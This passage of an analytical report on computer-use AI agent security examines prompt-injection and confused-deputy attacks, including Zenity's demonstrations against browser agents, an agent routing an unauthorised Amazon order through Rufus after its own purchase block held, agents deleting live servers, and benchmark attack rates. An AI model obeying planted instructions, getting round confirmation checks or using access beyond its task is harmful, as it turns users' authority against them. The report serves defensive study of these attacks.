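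Hardy traces the fault to the fact that the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own special permission, and no way to state which one it meant to use. His remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file can't pass one on, even if they know the file's name.

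In the invoice task, the account number in the email corresponds to the file name. The attacker can choose the account but can't send money to it. The agent holds the employee's session, so it ends up using the employee's authority to pay the account the attacker chose.

A capability would stop this attack only if it were narrow. If the employee could permit the agent to pay only one supplier, at the bank details the company already holds, a different account number in an email would not change where the money went. A capability to pay anyone would not prevent the attack. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from such attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted results. For a payment, that means checking whether the email could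 have determined the payee, as well as whether the agent had permission to pay.

Programmers could rewrite Hardy's compiler to state which of its two sources of authority it was using. A developer can ask a language model for the same statement, but planted text can influence the answer, so a separate program has to keep the two sources apart.

### Authority that is too wide, lasts too long or leaves no trace

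Delegation is the authority a user gives an agent, along with the limits on its scope and duration. Jones and colleagues found that current agents act with the user's credentials but without enforced limits on scope, and that they carry assumptions about their authority past the original task. They also found that other systems cannot tell the agent's actions from the user's.

The fullest recent demonstrations come from Zenity. The company sells security for AI agents and closed a $125 million funding round around the time it presented this work, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its research group showed attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on August 5, 2026. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports more than 20 security issues in total. The demonstrations show what an attacker can reach, but not how often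 attacks succeed.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* gives the clearest example of an agent with more authority than its task requires. The user asked the agent to summarise recent emails, one of which came from the attacker. The task required only permission to read a few messages, but the agent could also run code in the user's signed-in pages. The attacker used this to copy the inbox and share every file in the user's Google Drive, then took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts through the login codes or links that those services send by email.

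In the invoice task, an employee who gives the agent access to webmail may also give it a way into every service that sends login codes or password resets to that address, including services the employee never opened in the agent's browser.

The same attack gave the attacker's account permission to edit the files in Google Drive, and that authority outlasts the task. According to Zenity Labs, the permission survives a password change, the end of the user's sessions and a reset of two-factor authentication. On an accounting site, the equivalent might be a new saved payee or a recurring payment, which could cause another loss next month even if the employee closed the agent's session immediately.

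The third gap is attribution. When Jones and colleagues used a disguised button to trick Operator into making a simulated payment, the log entry looked the same as one for a user's own click. An auditor later checking the accounting site would see the employee's name beside the forged payment. The employee might be blamed for something the agent did, or an employee who had made a dishonest payment could blame the agent, because the site's log wouldn't show which of them had acted.

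The agent vendor's records might show that the agent pressed the button. They would show whether the account number came from the employee or the email only if the agent had recorded where its data came from, which most agents don't do.

### What Zenity reached, and how vendors responded

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* summarises the attacks, which all began with ordinary content such as an email, a calendar invitation or a social media post. The table gives the main results and what is known of each vendor's response.

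| Product | What the attacks reached | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Gmail, Google Drive, Slack, X and Claude accounts | Anthropic closed the first report as "Informative" and ruled a follow-up ineligible for its disclosure programme |
| Perplexity Comet | Local files, a 1Password vault and control of the computer | Perplexity blocked access to local files, but Zenity bypassed the block twice |
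| ChatGPT Atlas | WhatsApp, Amazon and a private GitHub repository | OpenAI acknowledged the risk and later updated its protections |
| Gemini in Chrome | An Amazon Web Services account, where the agent deleted live servers, and programs on the user's computer | Google patched everything Zenity reported |
| Edge with Copilot | The user's browsing history and a local database | Microsoft did not patch everything Zenity reported |

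SC Media is the source for the statements about Google and Microsoft. It reports that Google was the only company to fix all the flaws, and that it also paid a $1,000 reward. The other four companies replied that they couldn't reproduce a flaw, didn't consider it worth fixing, or had seen it before.

Perplexity's case shows that a vulnerability reported as fixed may still be exploitable. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) reported in March that Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem before Zenity published. Zenity later reached the local files again by using address formats that the block didn't cover. Each repair closed the route Zenity had reported, but the agent continued to follow planted instructions.

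The accounts of OpenAI's response differ too. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the Atlas and Claude findings as unpatched. According to Gulf News, OpenAI told reporters that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in 2026 and extended the same protections to browsing in the ChatGPT app. Both accounts can be true, since an update can make an attack harder without removing the agent's ability to carry it out. Zenity's demonstration doesn't cover the products that have since replaced Atlas.

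The dispute is partly about what counts as a vulnerability. Zenity says that no single line of code is at fault, and a bug-reporting programme may not be set up to handle such a report. Hardy's compiler had no faulty line either, but Tymshare still lost its billing records.

### One agent refuses a purchase and another completes it

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes the most instructive case for payments. A user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A planted comment sent the agent to the attacker's site, which redirected it to the user's Amazon account. The agent then filled the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

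Atlas then stopped at the final purchase button every time the researchers tried over a couple of days. They eventually had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. This required no injection, because the request came through the customer's account and appeared to be from the customer.

SC Media reported that Atlas had persuaded Rufus to swap a cheap item for an Xbox. In Zenity Labs' own account, the order was for a tablet, and Rufus wrongly described it as an Xbox afterwards. Both versions include the unauthorised order, which is the important part.

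Atlas and Rufus were both confused deputies. Atlas used the customer's authority for the attacker, and Rufus then accepted Atlas's request as the customer's. Atlas stayed within its limit, but the limit covered only a button, and Atlas could still buy through Rufus. Amazon could have covered both routes by requiring fresh approval for any order to a new address. Similarly, a company that bars an agent from pressing "Pay" should check whether the agent could make the same transfer through an assistant, a file import or a scheduled payment on its accounting site.

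Zenity Labs concludes that the limit on the purchase button was written into Atlas's code. That is plausible, since no planted text got past it, but the researchers only inferred it from Atlas's behaviour. They had earlier mistaken another block for a fixed limit, then found that it depended on a model's judgement.

### When does a confirmation prompt protect the payment?

Atlas's system prompt also told the model to ask the user before sending a message, but this rule depended on the model to follow it. Zenity Labs and Jones et al. both found that misleading content could cause an agent to act without the confirmation it would normally request.

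If the model decides when to ask the user for confirmation, the same model that reads an email also judges whether a payment is sensitive. Text in the email that makes the payment look routine can therefore cause a wrong payment and suppress the confirmation prompt. The two errors aren't independent, so the prompt adds less protection than a second check normally would.

When a prompt is enforced outside the model, a separate program or the accounting site itself intercepts every payment request and asks the employee each time. Nothing in the email can change whether the prompt appears. Jones and colleagues recommend that the model may flag an action as risky, but that the orchestrator or operating system should enforce the prompt by fixed rules.

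Planted text can still influence the prompt if the model writes its wording. An employee who sees "Complete the supplier payment?" is approving the agent's description of an action. The program should instead build the prompt from the request that it is about to send, and show:

- the payee's name and full account number;
- the amount and currency;
- the site that will receive the request;
- whether the bank details match those the company already holds, and where any new details came from.

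The last item matters most in the invoice task. The forged email and the prompt would show the same account number, so an employee who compared only those two would find nothing wrong. A notice that the number is new and came from an email gives the employee a reason to phone the supplier.

Approval must also apply only to the request shown to the user. It should lapse if the account number or amount changes afterwards, and nobody should be able to reuse it for a second payment. Jones and colleagues found no mechanism in current agents that compared the action a user approved with the action that followed. In Zenity Labs' test of Claude in Chrome, approval of a broad plan to read emails and help with Google Drive also covered giving the attacker access to every file.

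European Union rules on electronic payments require this kind of binding, with some exemptions. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code becomes invalid if either changes. The rules predate these agents, but they bind the code to the payment whether a person or an agent filled in the form.

Prompts also become less useful as they become more frequent. Jones and colleagues expect users who see many prompts to agree out of habit, and ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* raises the same concern about Claude's option to ask before acting. This problem remains even when the gate is outside the model, which is a reason to reserve prompts for actions like adding a payee and let the agent open an invoice without asking.

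### Giving the agent an identity of its own

Jones and colleagues recommend fresh authentication for payments, scoped and revocable tokens, and a cryptographic mark on each of the agent's actions. They didn't test any of these against their attacks. Parts of each idea are already in use, though often not where a computer-use agent needs them.

The simplest remedy is a separate account for the agent. On the accounting site, it might have permission to draft payments but not release them. The site would log the agent's actions under that account, and a forged invoice would produce only a draft. Any site with suitable user roles can support this today. The agent accounts in Microsoft's Windows preview exist only on the computer, so if the agent signs in to the accounting site as the employee, the site still records the employee.

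Scoped tokens limit what a program can do and for how long. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one service access to another, supports them, and Claude Code's narrower GitHub credentials are one example. But a computer-use agent usually works through web pages, where an ordinary sign-in gives it all of the user's rights. The site would have to offer a restricted session to limit the agent in the same way. Revoking a token stops only future requests, so it wouldn't remove the attacker from the shared files in Google Drive.

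Fresh authentication means the employee proves their identity again when a payment is due, even though the session is still open. Banks already do this. It works only if the agent can't supply the proof. A code sent to the mailbox the agent is reading adds almost no protection, as the attacks on Slack and X showed. The agent can't reach a prompt on the employee's phone unless the phone passes its messages to the computer.

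An agent's operator can attach a cryptographic signature to a web request, which lets the site verify which operator sent it and that nobody altered the signed parts. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a general format for these signatures in 2024. Web Bot Auth, a scheme for applying the format to bots and agents, was still a draft in 2025.

| Remedy | What it would change in the invoice task | State of use |
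|---|---|---|
| Separate agent account | The agent can draft a payment but not release it, and the log names the agent | Available where a site supports limited roles |
| Scoped, revocable token | The agent's authority covers set actions and expires | Common for direct connections between services, but not for ordinary web sessions |
| Fresh authentication | The employee must approve the payment through another device | In use at banks |
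| Signed agent request | The site can record which operator's agent sent the payment | General format published; agent scheme in draft in 2025 |

A valid signature shows the site that an agent sent the request, but not that the employee wanted it. If the email has misled the agent, the forged payment carries a valid signature too. Jones and colleagues therefore want each action tied to the user's explicit intent. For the invoice, the employee might sign a short instruction naming the supplier and a maximum amount, and the accounting site would reject anything outside it. The employee would have to sign before the agent opened the email, or at least without copying the account number from it.

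When an agent runs in the employee's own browser, its clicks and the employee's pass through the same program and session. To tell them apart, the browser would have to track which of them caused each request. If the agent fills in the form and the employee presses "Pay", labeling the request either "human" or "agent" would leave out the other's part in it.

### Who can read the agent's reasoning?

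Attributing an agent's actions more reliably requires better records, and the most detailed record is often the reasoning the agent writes before each action. In the invoice task, this reasoning could include the supplier's account number, passages from other emails and the agent's plan for the payment. Anyone who can read it may learn things that are not in the summary the employee sees. An attacker who reads it during the task also learns what the agent is about to do.

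Jones and colleagues are right to treat these reasoning traces as confidential, but their experiment is weak evidence that a remote attacker can obtain them. They ran OpenAI's Operator model in a Linux virtual machine and changed a logging function so that it saved the reasoning to a desktop file whose name suggested that only administrators could read it. They concluded that the model disclosed its reasoning because it took the file to be private.

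The altered function is a simpler explanation. The paper's code writes whatever text it receives to the file, regardless of how the model interprets the file's name. More importantly, the remote attacker in the paper's threat model couldn't have rewritten the platform's logging code.

In a further test, the researchers told the model to type its plan into a text editor. Planted text might be able to deliver that instruction, but the researchers gave it themselves. In another test, a fictitious developer tool returned the model's reasoning, but the researchers had to add that tool to the agent's environment. Together, these results show that an operator, a careless developer or someone with access to the machine could expose the traces, but not that the sender of an invoice could. OpenAI has since restricted where the traces can go.

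The traces are also poor evidence of why an agent acted. Jones and colleagues explicitly don't assume that the written reasoning reflects what happened inside the model. An auditor who finds "the user wants this supplier paid" in a trace knows only that the model wrote it, possibly after reading the attacker's email. For a disputed payment, a short orchestrator record of the request it sent, the source of the account number, and any approval the employee gave would be more useful than the trace and reveal less. The company could then keep the full reasoning for a shorter time and let fewer people read it.

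## How can the threats be organised into a taxonomy?

Suppose the company investigates the forged payment and traces the account number to an email. It could file the incident under prompt injection, excessive authority or poor records, and each label would be accurate. A taxonomy is a set of classes for sorting threats, and a good one should help the company choose. It should pass three tests:

- Two people who sort the same new attack separately put it in the same place.
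- The arrangement exposes gaps, meaning kinds of attack that nobody has yet tested or defended against.
- An attack's place points to a control, or at least to someone who could add one.

A taxonomy with a few broad classes is easy to apply consistently but gives little guidance on repairs, while one with many precise classes gives people more chances to disagree about how to classify a threat.

### Seven classes and three root weaknesses

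Jones and colleagues, the Microsoft team that tested Operator, sort the risks of computer-use agents into seven classes. The last column of the table shows what kind of thing each class names and is not part of their scheme.

| Class | What it covers | What the class names |
|---|---|---|
| Interface deception and perceptual mismatch | A page or control differs from what the agent believes it saw | A cause |
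| Remote code execution | A series of permitted actions ends by running an attacker's program | A consequence |
| Exposure of reasoning | The agent's written reasoning reaches someone who shouldn't read it | A consequence |
| Bypassed human confirmation | The agent acts without the approval it should have requested | A failed safeguard |
| Indirect prompt injection | The agent follows instructions planted in content | A cause |
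| Identity ambiguity and over-delegation | Other systems can't tell agent from user, and the agent has more authority than it needs | A standing weakness |
| Content harms | The agent repeats falsehoods or pieces together private data | A consequence |

An attack can belong to several classes at once, because it can have a cause, a consequence and a safeguard that failed to stop it. Jones and colleagues, who designed the classes, sorted one of their own attacks, a hidden payment button that misled Operator, in two different ways. Their table of evidence puts it in four classes: interface deception, bypassed confirmation, prompt injection and identity ambiguity. Their written account lists the same classes except prompt injection. The written account seems right, because the user's own request led the agent to the button, and the page, as they describe it, contained no planted instruction.

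The attack in which a forum post led to code execution falls under three classes, because an injection caused it, code execution resulted and confirmation failed. Some of the overlap comes from the definitions, since the interface deception class includes misuse of the agent's authority, which is also central to the over-delegation class.

The team never claims that the classes are mutually exclusive, and overlap does little harm in a checklist for testers. The gaps in the taxonomy matter more. No class covers loss of availability, although *Mind the Web* reports that planted text reliably stopped agents from working. Memory poisoning also has no class of its own, although the team's threat model includes it among the attacker's goals.

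Jones and colleagues also match their classes to six design principles. The four classes that apply to the hidden button match four of the six: verifying delegation, tracking where input came from, adding approval gates that depend on context, and ending sessions when the task ends. Their most direct remedy for that case, checking what a button does at the moment of the click, isn't among the six. For content harms, the only matching principle is to protect the agent's reasoning, which wouldn't stop it from repeating an invented statistic.

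The paper's abstract contains a shorter and better list. It traces the case studies to three root weaknesses:

- agents don't track where their input came from;
- the binding between the interface and the agent's actions is weak;
- nobody adequately controls the agent's memory and delegation.

Each item is a missing mechanism that a developer could build. The hidden button exploits weak binding, and the forum post exploits missing provenance. The list has no obvious place for leaked reasoning, which appears in a different list of four "systemic issues" later in the paper.

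### Do content harms need an attacker?

Two of the team's tests illustrate what it calls content harms. In one, the agent summarised a blog post and repeated its invented statistics and quotations without a warning. In the other, the agent was told to fill in a form quickly. It copied the user's name and phone number into the form from a text file on the machine, and sometimes submitted the form.

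The researchers planted the false blog post, as an attacker might. Nobody attacked the agent in the form test, so it is less clear that that result belongs in a security taxonomy.

One reason to leave accidents out is that attackers, unlike accidents, adapt, so a defence that is adequate against error may fail against an adversary, as can happen when an attacker times changes to a page. A class that included every false statement would also include most language model errors.

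The argument for including privacy failures that involve no attacker is that the user loses the same privacy as in an attack. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that many privacy failures happen while an agent works as designed, because it keeps too much data, reads too widely or sends data out through its tools. The remedies are limits on memory, screenshots and retention, which a company would set long before it tried to detect an attack. A taxonomy confined to attacks could easily omit these limits.

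A failure can reasonably be classed as a security problem if the agent broke a rule that a security policy should enforce. Moving a phone number from a private file to a website breaks a rule about where data may go, whatever the cause. Repeating an honest author's mistake breaks no such rule, so it is an accuracy problem. The planted blog post is a security problem because an attacker chose what the user would be told. A taxonomy can include the form test if it notes that no attacker was involved.

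### Can each attack have a single place?

The simplest alternative to the seven classes is to divide threats by whether they begin inside or outside the agent. *JARVIS or Ultron?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of a survey of threats to computer-using agents, reviews 124 papers and identifies eight threats of each kind.

The intrinsic threats are difficulty in understanding the interface, scheduling errors, misalignment with the user's intent, hallucination, overlong context, social and cultural concerns, slow responses, and errors in calling other software. The extrinsic threats are adversarial attacks, prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory attacks, backdoors, attacks on gaps in reasoning, system sabotage, and web hacking, in which a malicious user uses the agent to attack websites. For each threat, the survey also records its source, the part of the agent it affects,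 and the scenario in which it arises.

The division between intrinsic and extrinsic threats is hard to apply when an attacker changes a page while the agent is planning. The agent's slow response is an intrinsic weakness, but the change comes from outside. The survey allows for this combination by defining extrinsic threats to include outsiders who exploit intrinsic ones. Even so, two analysts could classify the same attack differently, depending on whether they focus on the weakness or the attacker.

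Chen, Liu and colleagues instead offer a decision rule that usually leads to one main label. They distinguish corruption of what the agent reads, corruption of what it plans or remembers, and abuse of how it acts. They then ask how the problem took effect:

- In objective corruption, the attacker's aim has become the agent's aim.
- In environmental misbinding, the agent's aim is intact, but the interface or its permissions redirect the result.
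- In scope overreach, neither of these clearly applies and the agent has gone beyond the task.

In the worked example, a customer asks an agent to download one invoice from a portal. A malicious banner on the portal contains an instruction to export the whole session history. The agent's upload permission is too broad, and no step requires the customer's approval. If the agent adopts the banner's instruction as its plan, the label is objective corruption. If the agent's goal is still only to download the invoice but the broad permission lets the export happen, the label is environmental misbinding. If the agent takes extra files without clear influence from an attacker, the label is scope overreach.

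The rule is clear, but applying it requires knowing what the agent was trying to do. The exported files would be the same in all three cases, and an agent's written reasoning is poor evidence of its aims. Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can look alike to an outside observer and that better records are still needed.

Microsoft developed a much older scheme, STRIDE, for its own products. The name comes from the initials of its six categories. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* defines the categories, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* pairs them with the security properties they threaten. The examples here apply the categories to the invoice task.

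| Threat | Property at risk | Example in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger's email passes for the supplier's |
| Tampering | Integrity | The wrong account number ends up in the payment form |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The employee denies making the payment, and the log can't settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent emails the contents of the mailbox to a stranger |
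| Denial of service | Availability | Planted text traps the agent in a loop |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A stranger gets to choose whom the company pays |

The forged payment could go in four of these rows. Microsoft's original memo, *The Threats To Our Products*, already described sophisticated attacks in which one minor break-in leads to another.

A computer-use agent also creates a harder problem for STRIDE. Analysts apply STRIDE to each element and connection in a diagram of how data flows through a system. If the diagram shows the model as one box, with the employee's request and the email as two arrows leading into it, the two mix inside the box, which the analyst doesn't examine. Tampering is also an awkward label, because the attacker only wrote an email and the agent had permission to fill in the form. Non-repudiation means that users can't perform an action and later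 deny it, but an employee whose agent made the payment may truthfully deny making it.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, give up on a single place. They reviewed 66 studies of AI agents in general and describe each threat with four sets of labels:

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the part of the system affected, such as planning or memory. $\mathcal{B}$ is the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, such as the boundary between agent and human or between agent and environment. $\mathcal{P}$ is the security property lost, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the threat. Each set can contain several labels, so the scheme does not need exclusive "internal" and "external" categories.

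This separates causes from consequences better than Microsoft's seven classes do. Baek and colleagues compare two studies of attacks on messages between agents. Both concern the same boundary, but one measured whether the attack redirected the agents' behaviour and the other how much personal data leaked. A scheme based only on boundaries would treat them as equivalent.

The labels don't record order or cause. An email that corrupts the agent's memory and later causes a payment could have the same labels as one that causes a payment first and corrupts the memory afterwards. The difference matters to the company because clearing the memory could have prevented the loss only in the first case.

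### Which gaps do the schemes expose?

A two-way grid seems well suited to exposing gaps, but only if an empty square means that nobody has looked there. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) built such a grid from 470 security advisories in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*. OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, a browser and the computer's command line.

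One taxonomy arranges threats in a grid of ten attack surfaces and six attack stages. The attack surfaces are the interfaces through which an attacker can interact with the system, ranging from incoming messages and installed add-ons to the container and the user's operating system. The stages are initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. Five come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The taxonomy adds context manipulation, in which the attacker changes the information the model relies on without running any code.

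The stages add the order that Baek and colleagues leave out. A forged invoice gains initial access as an email, manipulates the context, and has its effect when the agent makes the payment. The attack skips credential access and privilege escalation because the employee has already signed in. A defence that watches for stolen passwords or unusual permissions would therefore miss it.

None of the 190 advisories counted in February 2026 involved the operating system, the connection to the model's provider, or communication between agents. By April, six did, which Suwansathit and colleagues take as confirmation that they were right to include these three surfaces. This is modest support, since six is about 2% of the 280 advisories added in that period, and surfaces this broad were likely to have a few eventually. Still, a list based only on February's advisories would have omitted all three.

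The blank squares are less informative. The authors mark 26 of the 60 squares to show where an attacker could exploit a given surface at a given stage, so a blank reflects their judgement of what is possible rather than a lack of testing. They mark communication between agents at every stage, based on one advisory.

Advisory counts can also mislead. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the model's context, although any prompt injection has to pass through it. Advisories usually describe flaws in code, which may explain the low count.

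Baek and colleagues handle gaps more carefully by separating known threats from tested ones. They list 32 families of threats, then examine 22 experimental studies that released code, data or other materials. Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Human oversight and attacks that persist across sessions receive less attention, and only six of the 22 studies involve several agents. Baek and colleagues warn that these gaps exist in the studies they selected, and not necessarily in all research.

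A list drawn from past incidents is a poor guide to attacks that haven't happened yet. OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, says that it designed its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in response to actual incidents. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, gives the ten entries:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
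4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure inter-agent communication
8. Cascading failures
9. Human-agent trust exploitation
10. Rogue agents

The OWASP list covers several risks that Microsoft's seven classes don't treat separately, including compromised components and failures that spread from one agent to another. Memory poisoning has its own entry, which according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes effects that appear in later sessions. But the list mixes causes and consequences, so an email that replaces the agent's task and makes it run code would fit both goal hijack and unexpected code execution.

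The hidden payment button shows a gap that several schemes share. Only the first placement in this table comes from a scheme's own authors; the others are inferred from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Nearest place for the hidden payment button |
|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Four of the seven classes |
| *JARVIS or Ultron?* | An adversarial attack that exploits difficulty in understanding the interface |
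| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Environmental misbinding during operation |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | The interface between the agent's decisions and its tools, at the execution stage |
| Baek and colleagues | Environmental manipulation |
| STRIDE | Spoofing, elevation of privilege and repudiation |
| OWASP | Tool misuse, or identity and privilege abuse |

Only two of the taxonomies, by Jones and colleagues and by Chen, Liu and colleagues, have a class for an agent that chooses correctly but clicks the wrong thing. Both are specific to computer-use agents. The OpenClaw, Baek and OWASP taxonomies cover agents more broadly, including many that call tools by name. An agent that calls a payment function by name can choose the wrong function, but it can't click a payment form hidden under a different button.

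### From a class to a control

STRIDE was designed to help find remedies for threats, and Microsoft associates each category with a security control. For spoofing, the natural control is authentication. Verifying the sender's address would expose a stranger who imitates the supplier, but someone who has broken into the supplier's real mailbox could still send the agent a false account number from an authenticated address.

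*JARVIS or Ultron?* matches each of its 16 threats to at least one of 14 kinds of defence, but the listed defences may not cover every form of a threat. For example, one of the two defences listed for memory attacks is data sanitization, which the survey defines as removing corrupted material from training datasets. This wouldn't remove a false bank account that the agent saved last month. The survey also has no separate threat for excessive delegated authority or for actions that nobody can attribute, so a company can't use its table to find a control for either.

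Chen, Liu and colleagues' taxonomy is the most useful for choosing controls, because each of its three categories calls for different ones. Objective corruption calls for keeping sources separate and vetting tools. Environmental misbinding calls for narrower permissions and checks when the agent acts. Scope overreach calls for tighter limits on the task and on data collection.

Threats can also be grouped by the four stages of an agent's life, which suggests who should fix them. During creation, developers shape the model and its possible actions. During deployment, a company connects it to accounts, tools and permissions. During operation, the agent works with live content while users and operators supervise it. Maintenance covers changes after release, when part of the responsibility passes to those who run the add-on registries. Other schemes can easily miss one maintenance failure, where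 a defence that worked at launch stops working after an update to an accounting site the agent uses.

The rule for choosing a stage is harder to apply. It assigns an issue to the earliest stage at which someone introduced it or could still have constrained it. But a company could have prevented almost any bad payment at deployment by not connecting the agent to the accounting site. Read literally, the rule would place very few problems in the operation stage, yet the paper's table puts indirect prompt injection there.

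### Sorting by boundary and loss

This taxonomy is the report's own synthesis. It uses five boundaries that a computer-use agent can weaken and four properties that the user can lose. Four of the boundaries come from the three root weaknesses that Jones and colleagues identified. Provenance separates instructions from data, binding connects the screen to the action, and control of memory and delegation covers two boundaries, authority and the passage from one task to the next. The fifth boundary, between the machine and the outside, comes from the analysis of virtual machines.

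The examples in the grid all come from attacks and failures described in earlier sections.

| Boundary | Integrity | Confidentiality | Availability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and data | A forged invoice changes the payee | Planted text makes the agent post private data | Planted text traps the agent in a loop | A stranger's account number appears as the agent's own plan |
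| Screen and action | A harmless-looking button submits a payment | A transparent layer catches a click and sends a form to the attacker | A pop-up covers the link the agent needs | A hijacked click looks like an accidental miss |
| User and agent authority | An agent gets a shopping assistant to place an order | An agent asked to summarise emails shares every file in the user's Google Drive | An agent deletes live servers | The accounting site records the agent's click as the employee's |
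| Machine and outside | A forum post leads to code running in a container | An attacker reaches local files through the agent | No example | No example |
| One task and the next | A saved note redirects next month's payment | File access granted during one task lasts after it ends | No example | A saved note doesn't show that it came from an email |

To sort an attack, an analyst asks of each boundary whether the loss would still have happened if that boundary had held. If not, the analyst marks it. Each mark is then a place where a control could have worked. Here is the result for three of the attacks:

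| Attack | Boundaries that could have stopped it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | Instruction and data; user and agent authority | Integrity and accountability |
| Hidden payment button | Screen and action; user and agent authority | Integrity and accountability |
| Forum post that led to code execution | Instruction and data; machine and outside | Integrity, and confidentiality if the code copies session cookies |

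The hidden button case no longer counts as prompt injection, because a perfect separation of instructions from data would not have prevented that click. Bypassed confirmation is no longer a separate class of attack, because confirmation is a control on the agent's authority and its failure only explains why an attack succeeded.

The three empty cells are places to look next, though they reflect only gaps in the cases in the grid. System sabotage, which *JARVIS or Ultron?* lists as an extrinsic threat, would fill the cell for availability on the machine. Code running in a container might also alter the logs, causing a loss of accountability. A false note that a supplier is blocked could leave genuine invoices unpaid next month.

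The forged invoice fits this taxonomy least well. An account number isn't an instruction, so the relevant boundary is between facts the company has verified and facts a stranger has supplied. An analyst who took "instruction and data" literally would disagree with the table and not mark that boundary for the forged invoice.

The authority row does little to distinguish one attack from another, because narrower permissions would have limited nearly every attack in the grid. The accountability column has a similar weakness, because accountability is usually lost along with another property that the attacker was more interested in compromising.

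The grid covers only cases where the user is honest, the model is uncorrupted and the software around it is sound, so it leaves out malicious users, backdoors planted during training and compromised add-ons. A company worried about those threats would do better to start with the lifecycle stages of Chen, Liu and colleagues or with OWASP's list.

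## How often do attacks succeed against current agents?

Published attack success rates for computer-use agents range from 0% to more than 90%, partly because the models differ and partly because testers count different things as success. An agent that encounters planted instructions may ignore them, start to follow them and then return to the user's task, or carry them out completely. A tester who counts every attack the agent starts to follow will report a much higher rate than one who counts only completed attacks.

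### Starting an attack and finishing it

*WASP*, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, reports both counts. It tested agents in copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers store code. The attacker could write posts, comments or bug reports like any other user, but couldn't change the rest of the page. The attacker had 21 goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the user's account. *WASP* paired each goal with two ordinary requests and two ways of delivering the planted text, which gave 84 cases for each agent.

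A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the text had diverted the agent. A fixed rule then checked the website's final state to see whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal.

| Model | What the agent observed | Diverted | Completed the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | Tree and labelled screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% |
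| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | Accessibility tree | 85.7% | 16.7% |

Attacks on the o1 agent succeeded 86% or 17% of the time, depending on how success is counted. That agent had the worst results even though OpenAI had trained o1 to give text from web pages the lowest priority.

When the researchers reviewed one set of GPT-4o runs by hand, they saw hijacked agents click on irrelevant elements or return to the user's request. They call this "security through incompetence". The o1 results fit that explanation, since o1 is more capable and finished more of the attacks it started.

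Vendors have long since replaced all these models, so the rates don't describe current agents. The gap between the two columns still matters because it offers little reassurance about the invoice task. Deleting a project takes several steps that the user never asked for, and a weak agent may fail partway through. Entering a forged invoice takes only the steps that the employee did ask for, so an agent that can enter a genuine payment can also enter a forged one.

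### From a web page to the user's files

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that start on a website and take effect on the user's computer. They connected a virtual machine running Ubuntu to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The attacker could write only where those sites accept text from users. The user asked the agent for help with tasks such as installing software, while the attacker planted instructions to steal files, damage data or disrupt the computer. The researchers combined nine ordinary tasks with 24 harmful goals, each in four variants, to produce 864 cases.

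The main test started the agent on the page with the planted text, so it measured how the agent reacted to the text rather than how well it could navigate. A script checked whether the harm had occurred, and a language model judged whether the agent had at least tried to cause it.

| Agent | Attempted the attacker's goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use tools | 74.4% | 31.2% |
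| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use tools | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with its checks working | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Operator's low attack success rate depends on the researchers' assumption that attentive users would stop the attack when Operator paused to check with them.

These percentages can be higher than the chance that a single attack works, because Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the success rate for a single run could be anywhere from 14.3%, if the attack worked only once in every vulnerable case, to 42.9%, if it worked all three times. In some cases, the attack did work all three times.

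Stealing data was much harder for the agents than destroying it. On the forum, GPT-4o attempted 88.3% of the attacks on confidentiality but completed none, because it had to find a file, prepare its contents and post them. It completed 90.5% of the attacks on integrity, many of which needed only one command. A stronger model could complete more of the confidentiality attacks even if it were no easier to mislead.

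Of the three sites, attacks succeeded most often on the chat service. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a stranger's forum comment, and that sending data looks natural in a chat. Both reasons would also apply to email. More specific instructions from the user lowered the success rate, which is weak evidence that a narrow request such as the invoice task is safer.

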